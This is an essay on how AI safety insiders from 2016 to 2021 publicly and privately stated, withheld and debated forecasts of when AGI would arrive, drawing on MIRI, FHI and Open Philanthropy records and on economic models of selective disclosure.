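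The two developers exchanged loss curves, hoping that this would help them slow down. Six years earlier, worried rationalists had wanted to keep evidence such as a new loss curve from developers. The models in which firms can respond to one another support the exchange, because a firm is more likely to hold back if it can see its rival doing the same. But the exchange is only a few weeks old, and neither company has yet shown that it will stop at a limit.

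The fear of helping rivals persists. Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. But when METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

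This is the rationalists' argument for silence, made by a company that would also lose money if its rivals caught up. Outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more. METR had at least secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material, so readers know that the evidence is incomplete and roughly where the gaps are. METR could also freely share its main conclusions about risk.

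### Speaking bluntly about danger

Soares had been unsure about funding tests of AI's abilities, but he was sure that people should say how dangerous they think AI is. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he urges people, particularly those who work in policy, to name what they believe is the real problem plainly and without embarrassment. He recalls a dinner where he encouraged the guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest guest suggested that AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that AI might improve itself and wipe people out, and said this could start within three years.

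If that official is typical, tactful advisers were protecting politicians from an idea the politicians already had. Soares's better evidence comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Before publication, they asked roughly seven national security professionals to read it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares says this evidence is selective. Famous people they emailed without an introduction mostly didn't answer, and most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none would endorse it in public. So bluntness seems to have done Soares and Yudkowsky less harm than cautious people feared, though praise for a book is far less than a change in the law.

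The same events can support either side. SB 1047 was a Californian bill that would have required safety reports from AI companies. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. After the governor vetoed the bill in 2024, one of the drafters concluded that a milder bill might have passed, while Soares concluded that politicians had seen it as an attempt to protect established companies, because people who truly feared extinction would have asked for more than annual paperwork. He admits that the veto doesn't favour either reading. The drafter later found the book's endorsements surprising, but pointed out that bluntness might work in 2025 even if it would have failed in 2023.

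In the LessWrong discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, one reader supported Soares's call for courage despite disagreeing with him about a great deal. This reader did not believe that everyone would die, but thought people could show the same confidence in a milder position, such as that the threat is real and society should do more about it. Another warned against treating a belief as obvious when listeners find it strange, because they may feel that the speaker takes them for idiots and may not feel free to ask why anyone would believe it. Soares answered that he did not want anyone to feign certainty. He was thinking of people who lean towards a 90% chance of catastrophe but hedge because they fear looking overconfident to those who put it at 25%.

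### The title of *AI 2027*

AI timelines are hard to state plainly, because a timeline is a spread of probabilities and most listeners remember one number. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. It reached readers whom few forum posts reach, including J. D. Vance, the American vice president. Vance had read it shortly before an interviewer asked him whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. He said he didn't know, and worried that China would not pause too.

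Critics complained that the title misled people by sounding like a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. In a note on the scenario's website, the authors now explain that 2027 was their most likely single year when they published, but that their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI an even chance, were somewhat later. In an interview that September, Kokotajlo argued that AGI could arrive by 2029.

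Both descriptions can be accurate. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 12% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the other 43% spread thinly over later years or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that AGI arrives by the end of that year is only 32%, and the total does not pass 50% until 2029. In any forecast with a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes before the median. A scenario needs dates, and setting it in the most likely year is reasonable, but far more people see a title than read the probabilities behind it.

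Vaniver had described a related confusion in 2019. People who put most of their effort into preparing for AGI within ten years may think it will probably take longer, but others hear about the preparations and conclude that those preparing expect it that soon.

The 2019 commenter who listed the harms of poor discussion blamed it for the field's lack of credibility with outsiders. A prominent date can also damage the field's credibility. The forecaster in the example put the chance of reaching 2028 without AGI at 68%, so would not be surprised if that happened. Someone who knew only the title would think the forecast had failed, and might take the next warning less seriously.

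## What was said in public and in private, 2016 to 2021

People who were there disagree about how quiet the community was about AI timelines. A few documents date from the period, such as MIRI's strategy updates. Most of the other evidence is memories that people published two to eight years after the events, and some of it is rumour. The memories are mostly of private conversations, which outsiders cannot check.

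### The scare of 2017

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. A year later MIRI explained how this and other news had changed its staff's minds. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reports that senior staff now thought shorter timelines more likely, and gives four reasons:

- AI research was becoming more exciting and better funded, so more talented people would probably enter it.
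- More scholars took AGI seriously, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI laboratory had made it their stated goal.
- Research groups associated with AGI showed clearer signs of profitability.
- AlphaGo had beaten top players without any new conceptual breakthrough, so rivalling people in other areas might take fewer breakthroughs than MIRI had thought.

MIRI's researchers had not agreed on a date for AGI. On average, they thought AGI before 2035 was moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier, but they still put "medium-to-high probability" on AGI not arriving by then. If that phrase covers anything from 50% to 80%, readers learned only that the researchers saw a 20% to 50% chance of AGI before 2035.

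People were saying more alarming things in conversation. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held its second AI conference, at Asilomar in California. Taylor, who was at MIRI at the time, wrote four years later in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that another attendee had remarked that a "short timelines bug" was going around. Apparently a prominent researcher was persuading people that human-level AGI would arrive in 5 to 15 years. Taylor says that the leaders of MIRI and CFAR also came to believe in shorter timelines. One person noticed that his estimates only ever got shorter, and decided to make all the change he expected at once.

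William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, recalled something similar in December 2025, in a reply to Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). He described the "Great AI Timelines Scare of 2017", when a couple of leading machine-learning researchers who worked on safety began arguing for five-year timelines, largely because they expected scaling to work. AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero had also frightened people. MacAskill thinks the researchers were remarkably perceptive about scaling, but that their date was much too early. Many other people at the time, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff, expected AGI in 10 to 20 years.

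Taylor and MacAskill differ on whether one researcher or two started the scare, and on the dates the researchers gave. Neither names anyone. A third account comes from a participant in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a 2020 forum discussion with the FHI researcher Ben Garfinkel, who recalled a strong feeling a few years earlier that short timelines were more likely than not. The participant felt that something had gone wrong in how people reached their views on AI risk, but was not sure what.

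An anonymous post claimed that Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who later co-founded Anthropic, had misled MIRI's leaders about timelines. In 2019 a LessWrong commenter called the idea of MIRI deferring to Amodei "not even remotely reasonable", and another, who had lived with him, said the post was wrong about his motives. This surprised a third commenter, who had heard from machine-learning people at the conference, though never from anyone at MIRI, that Amodei had talked a lot about short timelines there and that everyone, including MIRI, was now scared. The two denials are compatible with what Taylor and MacAskill remember, since people can take up a subject because somebody raised it without deferring to that person. The denials do not confirm that Amodei was the researcher either Taylor or MacAskill had in mind.

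### The hush

The commenters were writing in a thread that CFAR opened in December 2019 to take questions from the public. A LessWrong user, Riceissa, had asked about reports from at least two sources that the leaders of MIRI and CFAR had very short AI timelines and thought catastrophe likely. The reports particularly concerned Anna Salamon, CFAR's president and a MIRI board member.

A commenter answered that there had been "something of a hush" about timelines among people working on existential risk since around the time of the Asilomar conference. People had quietly told the commenter that they were very worried, but had rarely explained why. The commenter added that many well-informed people explicitly recommended not sharing information about timelines. The commenter was referring to people at Open Philanthropy, OpenAI, MIRI and FHI, and did not remember ever discussing the subject with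 anyone at CFAR.

The commenter found this strange in a community whose leading writers had published their reasoning about AI for over a decade, and compared it to a herd running from a danger that most of its members had not seen. DeepMind made visitors to its offices sign confidentiality agreements and required employees to get permission for blog posts about AI, and the commenter guessed that these rules caused much of the silence. If so, some of the silence that seemed to be a principled response to a dangerous subject served to protect the company's business.

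This account is an insider's recollection, though it dates from less than three years after the silence began. It gives a general impression and does not identify specific conversations.

Others in the thread thought there was little to reveal. They quoted MIRI's statement about 2035 and several public remarks by Yudkowsky, and one said that MIRI had discussed short timelines "out loud in many places". Riceissa had already read all of these, and had asked because they did not sound like the private reports and Riceissa wanted to understand the difference.

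### What the public record contained

Yudkowsky came closest to giving a timeline in March 2016. He wrote that if asked for a specific year, he would throw up his hands and say that nobody else had good knowledge of it either. But if he had to infer a probability distribution from his own behaviour, he seemed to be planning for AGI between 8 and 40 years away. He added that the lower limit was partly due to how little he thought he could do in less than eight years.

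In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky published *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. The title refers to psychology experiments in which smoke entered a room where people were waiting. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but people in groups were slower to act because each was afraid of looking foolish in front of the others. A fire alarm helps because it lets everyone react without embarrassment, even though it may be weaker evidence of fire than smoke.

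Yudkowsky argued that no such signal would come before AGI. Five years before an important invention appeared, even scientists close to it had often thought it was decades away. He thought nobody outside the leading project could confidently predict AGI more than a year or two ahead, and that people would probably stay about as uncertain as they were in 2017 until very shortly before it arrived. After each breakthrough, they still would not know how many more they needed.

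The essay gave people reasons to act without a date, so it did little to satisfy anyone who suspected that Yudkowsky had one in mind. In the discussion that followed, one commenter disputed the claim that strong AI was five to ten years away and needed no concepts beyond those in papers already published. Someone replied that Yudkowsky was only "vaguely implying a shorter timeline". He may have been vague to keep his views secret, or because he thought, as he had said the year before, that nobody could give a useful date. He was willing to go on record, and in 2017 he also made a public bet, at even odds, with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030.

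Open Philanthropy was more explicit. In a 2016 post, it argued that advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, notes in the first post of her Substack that Open Philanthropy used 8,500 words to justify this claim, which shows how bold it then seemed.

In 2018 Ray Arnold published *"Taking AI Risk Seriously" (thoughts by Critch)*, which passed on the views of the AI researcher Andrew Critch. Arnold urged readers to adopt timelines "shorter and more explicit" than those they had held two years earlier, and to let them influence specific decisions. The post includes the view that a timeline of thirty years "seems quite likely". According to the commenter who described the hush, much of Arnold's belief came from trusting somebody closer to the research. Arnold therefore stated the conclusion openly but could not lay out all the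 evidence for it.

Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had given one of the plainest estimates. Commenters in the 2019 thread said that in 2011 he had put the chance of AGI at 10% by 2018 and 50% by 2028. One believed he still stood by the 2028 estimate but could not find a recent quotation.

Another commenter thought it would be surprising if Legg's figure had not moved after eight years, but AI would have had to progress only slightly faster than Legg expected for the figure to stay at 50%. Legg originally gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, including a 10% chance by 2018. Since AGI had not arrived by 2018, the chance of it arriving by 2028 fell to 40 out of 90, or about 44%.

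Daniel Kokotajlo was also posting his own timelines on LessWrong by 2020, before he joined OpenAI. People who wanted to publish a date could, and some did under their own names.

### Eight forecasts at Oxford

The best numerical evidence of what insiders privately believed comes from Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked at FHI. In 2017 he asked some of its well-known staff, though not Bostrom, to draw a curve showing the probability that AGI would have arrived by each future year. Each person's median is the year in which their curve crosses 50%. Participants drew their curves without seeing one another's.

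Ord gave the results in December 2025, in the same discussion as MacAskill. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle value is 2034, 17 years after the exercise, and it stays the same if any one answer is removed. The average is about 2041, because two people expected AGI much later than the rest.

Ord was looking at the curves as he wrote, so his account is better evidence than an unaided memory. MacAskill recalled that Ord's median in 2017 was 15 years away, while Ord's own record shows 2034, which was 17 years away. The error is small, but nearly all the other evidence about private timelines in 2017 comes from memories like MacAskill's.

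Putting the estimates together shows where public and private statements differed:

| Date of estimate | Whose estimate | What it was | Public at the time? | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Legg | 50% by 2028 | Yes | Commenters' report in 2019 |
| March 2016 | Yudkowsky | Planning for 8 to 40 years, or 2024 to 2056 | Yes | Contemporary statement |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | More than 10% by 2036 | Yes | Contemporary document |
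| 2017 | One or two researchers | 5 years, or 5 to 15 years | No | Memories from 2021 and 2025 |
| 2017 | Advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff, among others | 10 to 20 years | No | Memory from 2025 |
| April 2017 | MIRI | "Medium-to-high probability" of no AGI by 2035 | Yes | Contemporary document |
| 2017 | Eight FHI staff | Medians from 2024 to 2079, with the middle at 2034 | No | Records that Ord described in 2025 |

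The dates given in public and in private overlap more than talk of silence would suggest. Nobody who had read Yudkowsky and Legg in 2016 should have been astonished that FHI staff expected AGI in the 2030s. The main difference is that the public estimates were less precise. Someone who privately gave AGI a 50% chance by 2036 could truthfully publish "more than 10%", but so could someone who gave it 12%, and readers could not tell which estimate the author held.

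Yudkowsky later complained about the effect of such statements. He imagined himself on a sinking steamship, urging passengers towards the lifeboats, when a man in a more expensive suit announces a 10% chance that the ship will take on enough water to sink as early as the next week. But the medians in Ord's exercise came from FHI staff, so they do not show that Open Philanthropy's private timeline was shorter than its published one. Ord also did not say why the medians went unpublished for eight years. The exercise was informal, and nobody may have thought of publishing it.

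### A confidential talk in 2018

One LessWrong commenter did describe deliberate secrecy about timelines themselves. In December 2025 the commenter recalled attending a private talk on AI in 2018, hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked with closely or regarded as senior advisers. The commenter said the hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but demanded that listeners keep this confidential.

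The hosts reasoned that openness would persuade other people that AI was important to get involved with, but not that the risk was high. In Bostrom's terms, they were worried about an attention hazard. The argument that AI might be catastrophic is longer and less welcome than the claim that AI is coming soon, which appeals to investors and governments.

Most defenders of silence thought that sharing a date alone was fairly harmless, but worried about sharing the reasons behind it. The hosts went further and didn't want outsiders to know that they even took short timelines seriously. The commenter believes this secrecy strongly influenced what Open Philanthropy believed and what it signalled to others.

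The commenter was still bound by confidentiality and gave no names or details, so the story is hard to confirm or refute. It fits the 2019 description of people around Open Philanthropy advising against talking about timelines, but the two accounts may come from the same small circle, so they should not count as fully independent.

Others in the 2025 discussion gave some support to the idea that public and private views differed. One commenter recalled that many of Open Philanthropy's staff had median AI timelines of less than 30 years. MacAskill had the impression that people around the organisation generally expected AI sooner than its researcher Cotra's 2020 report suggested. That report was the best-known public estimate from anyone there.

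Publication can also lag behind private knowledge without anyone hiding anything. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy published a report on how quickly AI might take off about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Someone who had helped build the report's model recalled that the basic argument already existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021. Davidson then spent a year adding features, answering reviewers and checking the results. An outsider might have been suspicious, seeing only that an organisation with money at stake published its faster scenarios after the rest of the world had become excited about AI. Another commenter, who had watched the team at work, raised this suspicion but rejected it, noting that the team's reports usually took more than a year and ended with a slow round of expert review.

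### MIRI closes its research

MIRI's secrecy about its technical work is much better documented, because MIRI announced it. In its 2017 update, MIRI said that some exploratory research would stay private at least until late that year, partly "to lower the risk of marginally shortening AGI timelines". It also endorsed a norm that research groups should err on the side of keeping results private when the results might hasten AGI and it was unclear whether the benefits of sharing them outweighed the risks.

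In November 2018, *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (Nate Soares, 2018) extended this to most of MIRI's work. Under the new policy, which Soares called "nondisclosed-by-default", MIRI would keep results internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

Soares's main argument about danger was that nobody could tell in advance where an insight would lead. MIRI was trying to reduce basic confusion about concepts such as optimisation, and he said success might resemble either interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic gives upper and lower bounds for every result, which makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing something like it would be safe. A programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about probability, but probability theory was central to how people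 discovered machine learning.

Soares also gave reasons that had less to do with danger. Researchers who expected to publish everything avoided ideas they had not yet checked for possible misuse, and he thought these might include most of the important ones. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Explaining half-formed ideas also took time and helped few people. He compared MIRI's work at the time to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who recorded his intuitive understanding of electromagnetism in hundreds of pages. Most scientists could sensibly wait for James Clerk Maxwell to reduce those pages to a few equations.

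Soares's explanation of the policy does not suggest that MIRI secretly expected AGI soon. He argued that short timelines made this kind of secrecy less important. If existing deep learning was already close to AGI, MIRI's theories would arrive too late to help developers much. The theories would be dangerous mainly if AGI was further off and others had time to build on them. Soares did write that MIRI was in a hurry and that many of its staff thought short timelines at least plausible. But he also said that staff disagreed about timelines and that he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

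He expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, raise money and get outside criticism, and would be less useful to researchers elsewhere. He still expected its own research to go faster overall.

### How the secrecy worked in practice

Taylor left MIRI in 2017, before this announcement, but remembers the earlier period of private projects. She says MIRI told researchers not even to ask each other what they were working on, because a colleague on a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch.

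A commenter pointed out that such rules are routine in military and intelligence work, where people often cannot mention a project to colleagues in their own group. Taylor replied that this rule protected almost nothing, because it hid only who had recently joined a secret project, and anyone hoping to learn about AI from such clues would do better to read published papers. Researchers could have said that they were working on something secret without saying what it was.

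Soares remembers the origin of the rule differently. He says that researchers wanted to do closed research but kept getting stuck on whether the results, the direction of the work or the list of participants counted as private. He says he told them to come to him if they had trouble, so that they could get back to research. Taylor remembers hearing the policy from management at a meeting and objecting to it, though she accepts that not everyone recalls it and that MIRI may later have changed it. They could both be giving honest accounts, since employees can hear an executive's offer of help as an instruction.

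A researcher who later worked on a project with Soares came to think that the team had shared too little. The worry had been that Soares's way of thinking might spread through the safety community to OpenAI and speed up its work. The researcher at first roughly estimated a 45% chance that this way of thinking was useful. If it was, they gave it a 15% chance of spreading if the team was careful and a 50% chance if the team talked to many people, for a combined risk of about 7% to 22.5%. They later cut the 45% to 15%, which lowered the risk to about 2% to 7.5%.

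The researcher warned that all these numbers were very rough and that a 10% chance is hard to tell from a 1% chance in such cases. Soares commented that thinking you might have ideas that could speed up AI is very different from being confident that any particular idea works. Another participant had heard that MIRI's confidentiality norms were "fairly paralyzing" for some people.

MIRI later became more open. According to a statement on its behalf, Soares and Yudkowsky felt their past research had failed, and MIRI had become more convinced of the value of candid conversation in the wider community. They also gave up less by sharing their views than before, because they were spending less time on their own research.

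### The forecast that Taylor did not publish

The 2018 policy covered research results and did not forbid discussing timelines, so Taylor's account of being discouraged from posting a forecast is a separate matter. That account rests on her memory alone, and she does not say who discouraged her. She says the post would have resembled forecasting work she published later, and she invites readers to judge how dangerous that work was.

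Taylor also recalls that people made considerable efforts to convince her that AGI was probably coming soon, and that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract. Someone in the community told her that if she expected AGI later, she must think she was better than Yudkowsky at judging whose reasoning to trust. Taylor says Yudkowsky would strongly reject that way of arguing.

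Taylor doubted that AGI was close, so the forecast she kept to herself would probably have given a longer timeline. People who feared that a discussion would speed up AI had a reason to discourage it whatever date its author predicted. In this case, they may have kept a dissenting view from the people who most needed to hear one.

Soares replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but that he felt misunderstood in several places, including on timelines. Taylor's post had given the impression that he claimed the pieces needed for AGI were already in the published literature, and even that he had identified them. As Soares remembered it, Taylor had argued that AGI would not arrive in their lifetimes, and he had answered in exasperation that, for all anyone knew, the missing insights were already in print and somebody only had to put them together.

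Taylor edited the post to make clear that Soares had not called this likely. She added that she had taken the remark as his real view because he had also been talking about AI arriving within 20 years. Soares, an executive, had meant to show that nobody could be sure of a long timeline, but Taylor, an employee, thought he was predicting a short one. Some of the alarming private reports that reached people like Riceissa may have started with similar misunderstandings.

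### Who withheld what, and from whom

In the clearest case of withholding, which concerned methods, MIRI kept technical results from everyone outside it and sometimes from its own researchers. It said openly that it was doing this and explained why, so outsiders at least knew they were not seeing the work.

Forecasts of when AGI might arrive were easier to find. Legg, Yudkowsky and Open Philanthropy had all published something on the subject, but most people kept their median estimates private. The hosts of the 2018 talk asked their listeners to conceal that they took short timelines seriously. The hosts were concerned about outsiders who might want to join in building AI. Taylor's forecast, by contrast, would have gone to fellow rationalists, and the supposed danger was the discussion among them.

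The accounts conflict most over whether people would explain their reasons in private. The commenter who described the hush said that well-informed people would not explain their fears even to others in the community. But another participant in the 2019 thread had spoken to Soares a month earlier and heard the same arguments that Yudkowsky had published in 2017. This suggests that Soares, one of MIRI's leaders, had no unpublished argument that he was willing to share in private.

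MacAskill's memory suggests that the missing argument may have been the case for scaling, which the researchers who alarmed people in 2017 were making. That case hardly appears in MIRI's public explanation of that April. MIRI comes closest to it in a footnote, observing that existing techniques met surprisingly few obstacles when DeepMind applied them to Go with a great deal of computing power. If people did keep the case for scaling quiet, they did so only briefly. OpenAI announced GPT-2 two years after the Asilomar conference and published its scaling laws a year after that.

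## How withheld evidence changes what a listener should believe

Suppose an outsider in 2018 wanted to know whether AGI was near. Some insiders had published their views while others were keeping quiet, so the outsider saw filtered evidence, meaning evidence that someone has selected before passing it on. The outsider couldn't recover the missing parts, but knowing that people were holding something back was a clue. How much it should have changed the outsider's mind depends on who was silent and why.

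### The clever arguer

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer may say only true things but can leave out inconvenient ones. For example, the arguer can point out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. Each such fact makes a diamond more likely, so an arguer with enough facts to choose from could apparently make a careful listener believe anything.

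As with Davis's coin flips, the listener has to consider how the speaker chose what to mention. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the Monty Hall problem. One of three doors hides $100,000. A contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 2 to reveal an empty room. The contestant's best choice depends on the host's rule for opening doors. If the host always opens an empty room that the contestant didn't pick, the contestant should switch to door 3. If the host opens door 2 whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely to hide the money. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has picked the money, the contestant should keep door 1.

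In the comments, Yudkowsky described how a listener's belief about the diamond should change while the arguer talks. The belief starts at 50% and rises with each point, because the arguer might have many more. It drops sharply when the arguer says "Therefore" and stops, because the listener now knows there are no more points. Another commenter imagined lightning killing the arguer just after the words "and here's why". The listener should then stay at almost exactly 50%, because a lightning strike, unlike running out of points, isn't evidence about the diamond.

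Courts deal with one-sided arguers by hearing from both sides, since either the prosecution or the defence will have a motive to present any given piece of evidence. Yudkowsky thinks that this is almost as good as having one curious investigator when a question has only two possible answers, but that many real questions have more. This method also fails if one side thinks its best evidence is too dangerous to present.

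The essay warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument as filtered. People annoyed by an argument usually know the subject well enough to have heard the best points on their own side. They have no reason to suppose the arguer is hiding new ones, and the evidence the arguer presents still counts against their view. Someone who has heard only one side of an unfamiliar dispute should be much more careful.

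The economist Robin Hanson commented that people really want to know how doctors, lawyers, parents and so on typically filter the evidence they share. With AI timelines, a listener needs to know how often insiders published evidence for an early date compared with evidence for a late one.

### Ten insiders, four reports

As an invented example, suppose ten insiders each have one private piece of evidence, or signal, about whether AGI is near. Each signal points to either "soon" or "late" and is right with probability 0.7. Insiders always publish "late" signals, but they publish "soon" signals only one time in five because they fear speeding up AI. A listener who starts with a 50% belief that AGI is near sees three "late" reports, one "soon" report and six silences.

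The evidence is easiest to combine using odds, the chance that AGI is near divided by the chance that it isn't. The listener's odds start at 1. Each "soon" report multiplies them by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each "late" report multiplies them by 3/7. Odds of *o* correspond to a probability of *o*/(1 + *o*).

A listener who ignores the silences gets:

odds = (3/7)³ × (7/3) = 9/49 ≈ 0.18, or a probability of about 16%

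Insiders' reluctance to publish evidence that AGI is near doesn't change how much weight a listener should give to the one such report they did publish. The reluctance makes a report like this one-fifth as likely whether or not AGI is near, so the report favors "near" over "not near" as strongly as it would if insiders published freely.

But the silences matter too. If every insider has a signal and always publishes a "late" one, each silence must be a hidden "soon". The listener has then in effect seen seven "soon" signals and three "late" ones:

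odds = (7/3)⁷ × (3/7)³ = (7/3)⁴ ≈ 29.6, or a probability of about 97%

Now suppose each insider has only a 50% chance of having any signal at all. If AGI is near, the chance that a given insider is silent is 0.5 for having nothing to report, plus 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 for hiding a "soon" signal, which comes to 0.78. If AGI is not near, it is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.62. Each silence therefore multiplies the odds by 0.78/0.62, or about 1.26:

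odds = (9/49) × 1.26⁶ ≈ 0.73, or a probability of about 42%

The reports are the same in all three calculations. The table shows how the answer depends on the chance that an insider has no signal.

| Chance that an insider has no signal | Each silence multiplies the odds by | Probability that AGI is near |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.33 | 97% |
| 10% | 1.91 | 90% |
| 25% | 1.56 | 72% |
| 50% | 1.26 | 42% |
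| 75% | 1.10 | 24% |
| 90% | 1.03 | 18% |

The listener can't easily work out that chance from the reports. If AGI is near and everyone has a signal, the listener should expect on average 3 "late" reports, 1.4 "soon" reports and 5.6 silences. If AGI is not near and half the insiders have no signal, the averages are 3.5, 0.3 and 6.2. The mix the listener saw is only about 1.6 times as likely in the first situation as in the second.

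Insiders may also withhold "late" signals, as Taylor probably did with her unpublished forecast. If everyone has a signal but insiders publish only half of the "late" ones, the answer falls from 97% to 36%. If they are equally reluctant to publish either kind, the listener learns nothing from silence and the answer returns to 16%. A DeepMind employee whose contract forbade talking about AI would have stayed silent whichever signal they had, so listeners should not have treated that silence as evidence.

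### Why a seller's silence gives him away

Economists have studied the same problem in shops and stock markets. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes of apples who can't lie but can say as little as he likes. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them.

If the seller says nothing about how many apples are in his box, buyers should conclude that it is empty, because with three apples he could have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", they should conclude that he has exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". Since buyers assume the worst that his words allow, he does best to state the true number. Economists call this unravelling, because each seller with something better than the worst to report has a reason to speak.

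Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who can hide any of his data about a product but can't falsify it. If buyers can tell when he is hiding something, they assume it is very unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so he does best by disclosing everything relevant.

Someone who treats every silence about timelines as a hidden "soon" is as sceptical as these buyers, but that scepticism is justified only if the listener knows that the silent person has evidence. Milgrom noted that his model in effect lets buyers verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested making the amount of data random and impossible to check, but did not pursue the idea.

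*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) considers company managers who may have nothing to report. Managers with good news announce it, while those with bad news keep quiet and pass for managers with no news. Investors should therefore lower their valuation of a silent company somewhat, but they can't assume the worst.

Grossman's apples show how large the effect is. Suppose a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100, and there is a 50% chance that the seller hasn't counted them and so can't say anything. Buyers should then expect about 41 apples in an unlabelled box. A seller who has counted 60 will say so, but one who has counted 30 will keep quiet and be paid as if there were 41. If there is only a 10% chance that the seller hasn't counted, buyers should expect about 24, so a seller who has counted fewer than that still gains by keeping quiet. If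 the seller has certainly counted, they should expect zero.

Much of the evidence about timelines is harder to check than a seller's statement about the number of apples, which a buyer can count afterwards. Grossman contrasts such statements with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can easily verify, and much of the evidence about timelines is closer to the doctor's claim. An insider who wanted to prove a short timeline might also have nothing convincing to show except the experiment or idea that seemed too dangerous to share.

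The second difference is that silence reveals less of what an insider is hiding. Buyers who guess the number of apples learn everything the seller was hiding, while a listener who guesses that an insider has a short timeline learns roughly when the insider expects AGI, but not how anyone might build it. Most defenders of silence thought that a date alone was fairly harmless, so revealing it this way would not have worried them much.

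Disclosure itself can also do harm. Dye sets aside "proprietary" information, whose release could change a company's future earnings, because the reasons to keep it private are obvious. If an insider's reasons really could speed up AI, they resemble a trade secret more than a count of apples, and the insider might hide them even while wanting listeners to believe the conclusion.

### The accusation of a scam

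Taylor's July 2019 LessWrong post, "The AI Timelines Scam", was about insiders who stated their conclusion but kept their reasons secret. They said that AGI was near but that their reasons were too dangerous to share, because sharing them might help someone build AGI soon. Taylor thought people were under strong pressure to predict AGI soon, whether or not they were aware of it. She cited a survey of technology executives, 73% of whom apparently expected a "singularity", or runaway technological progress, within ten years.

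An honest insider with dangerous knowledge would have to make the same three statements. Joseph Rotblat could have made them about the atomic bomb in 1939, and the physics would have supported him. So the pattern alone can't show that somebody is running a scam. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely people are to make these statements when they are true than when they are false.

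Suppose insiders have strong secret evidence in 30% of the cases where AGI is near and in 5% of the cases where it isn't, and that they always announce that AGI is near when they have such evidence. When they don't have it, suppose they still make the announcement 40% of the time, because they gain from it or have picked up the belief from friends. The announcement then has a 58% chance of appearing if AGI is near and a 43% chance if it isn't. **A listener who started at 50% should move only to about 57%.** If insiders without strong evidence made the announcement 5% of the time instead of 40%, the listener should move to about 77%. These numbers are also invented, but the difference between the two results shows that the listener mainly needs to know how often insiders make such announcements without good evidence.

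People who make unfounded claims normally risk having someone check their reasons. Secrecy removes that risk, so a listener has to judge the claim by things like the speaker's past predictions and what the speaker stands to gain. A secret argument should therefore usually change a listener's beliefs less than a public one would, but it should still change them a little.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog *Slate Star Codex*, objected to several parts of Taylor's post. He was wary of using "scam" or "lie" for honest reports of unconsciously biased reasoning. He expected that Taylor would be offended if he called her a liar and then explained that he only meant she was probably a bit biased, like everyone else. Taylor replied that she didn't know how aware the fraudster Bernie Madoff was that he was lying, but she did know that he had run a pyramid scheme.

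Alexander also agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, but didn't think that made the opposite view right. Most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits. Another commenter answered that nonprofits and academics gain even more than businesses from calling a technology dangerous, because such warnings make people seek their advice.

Alexander's strongest point was that Taylor had looked for bias on only one side. He thought somebody could write an equally compelling essay about bias towards long timelines, or towards almost any opinion. Taylor said she could not have written one, though she accepted that people are under pressure to agree with mainstream views, which included fairly long timelines. Another commenter supported Alexander, saying long timelines were the dominant view among AI researchers. Many of them feared the field would lose funding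 and credibility if a hype bubble burst, as it had in earlier "AI winters". A researcher with that fear had a reason, unrelated to information hazards, to play down evidence that AGI was coming soon.

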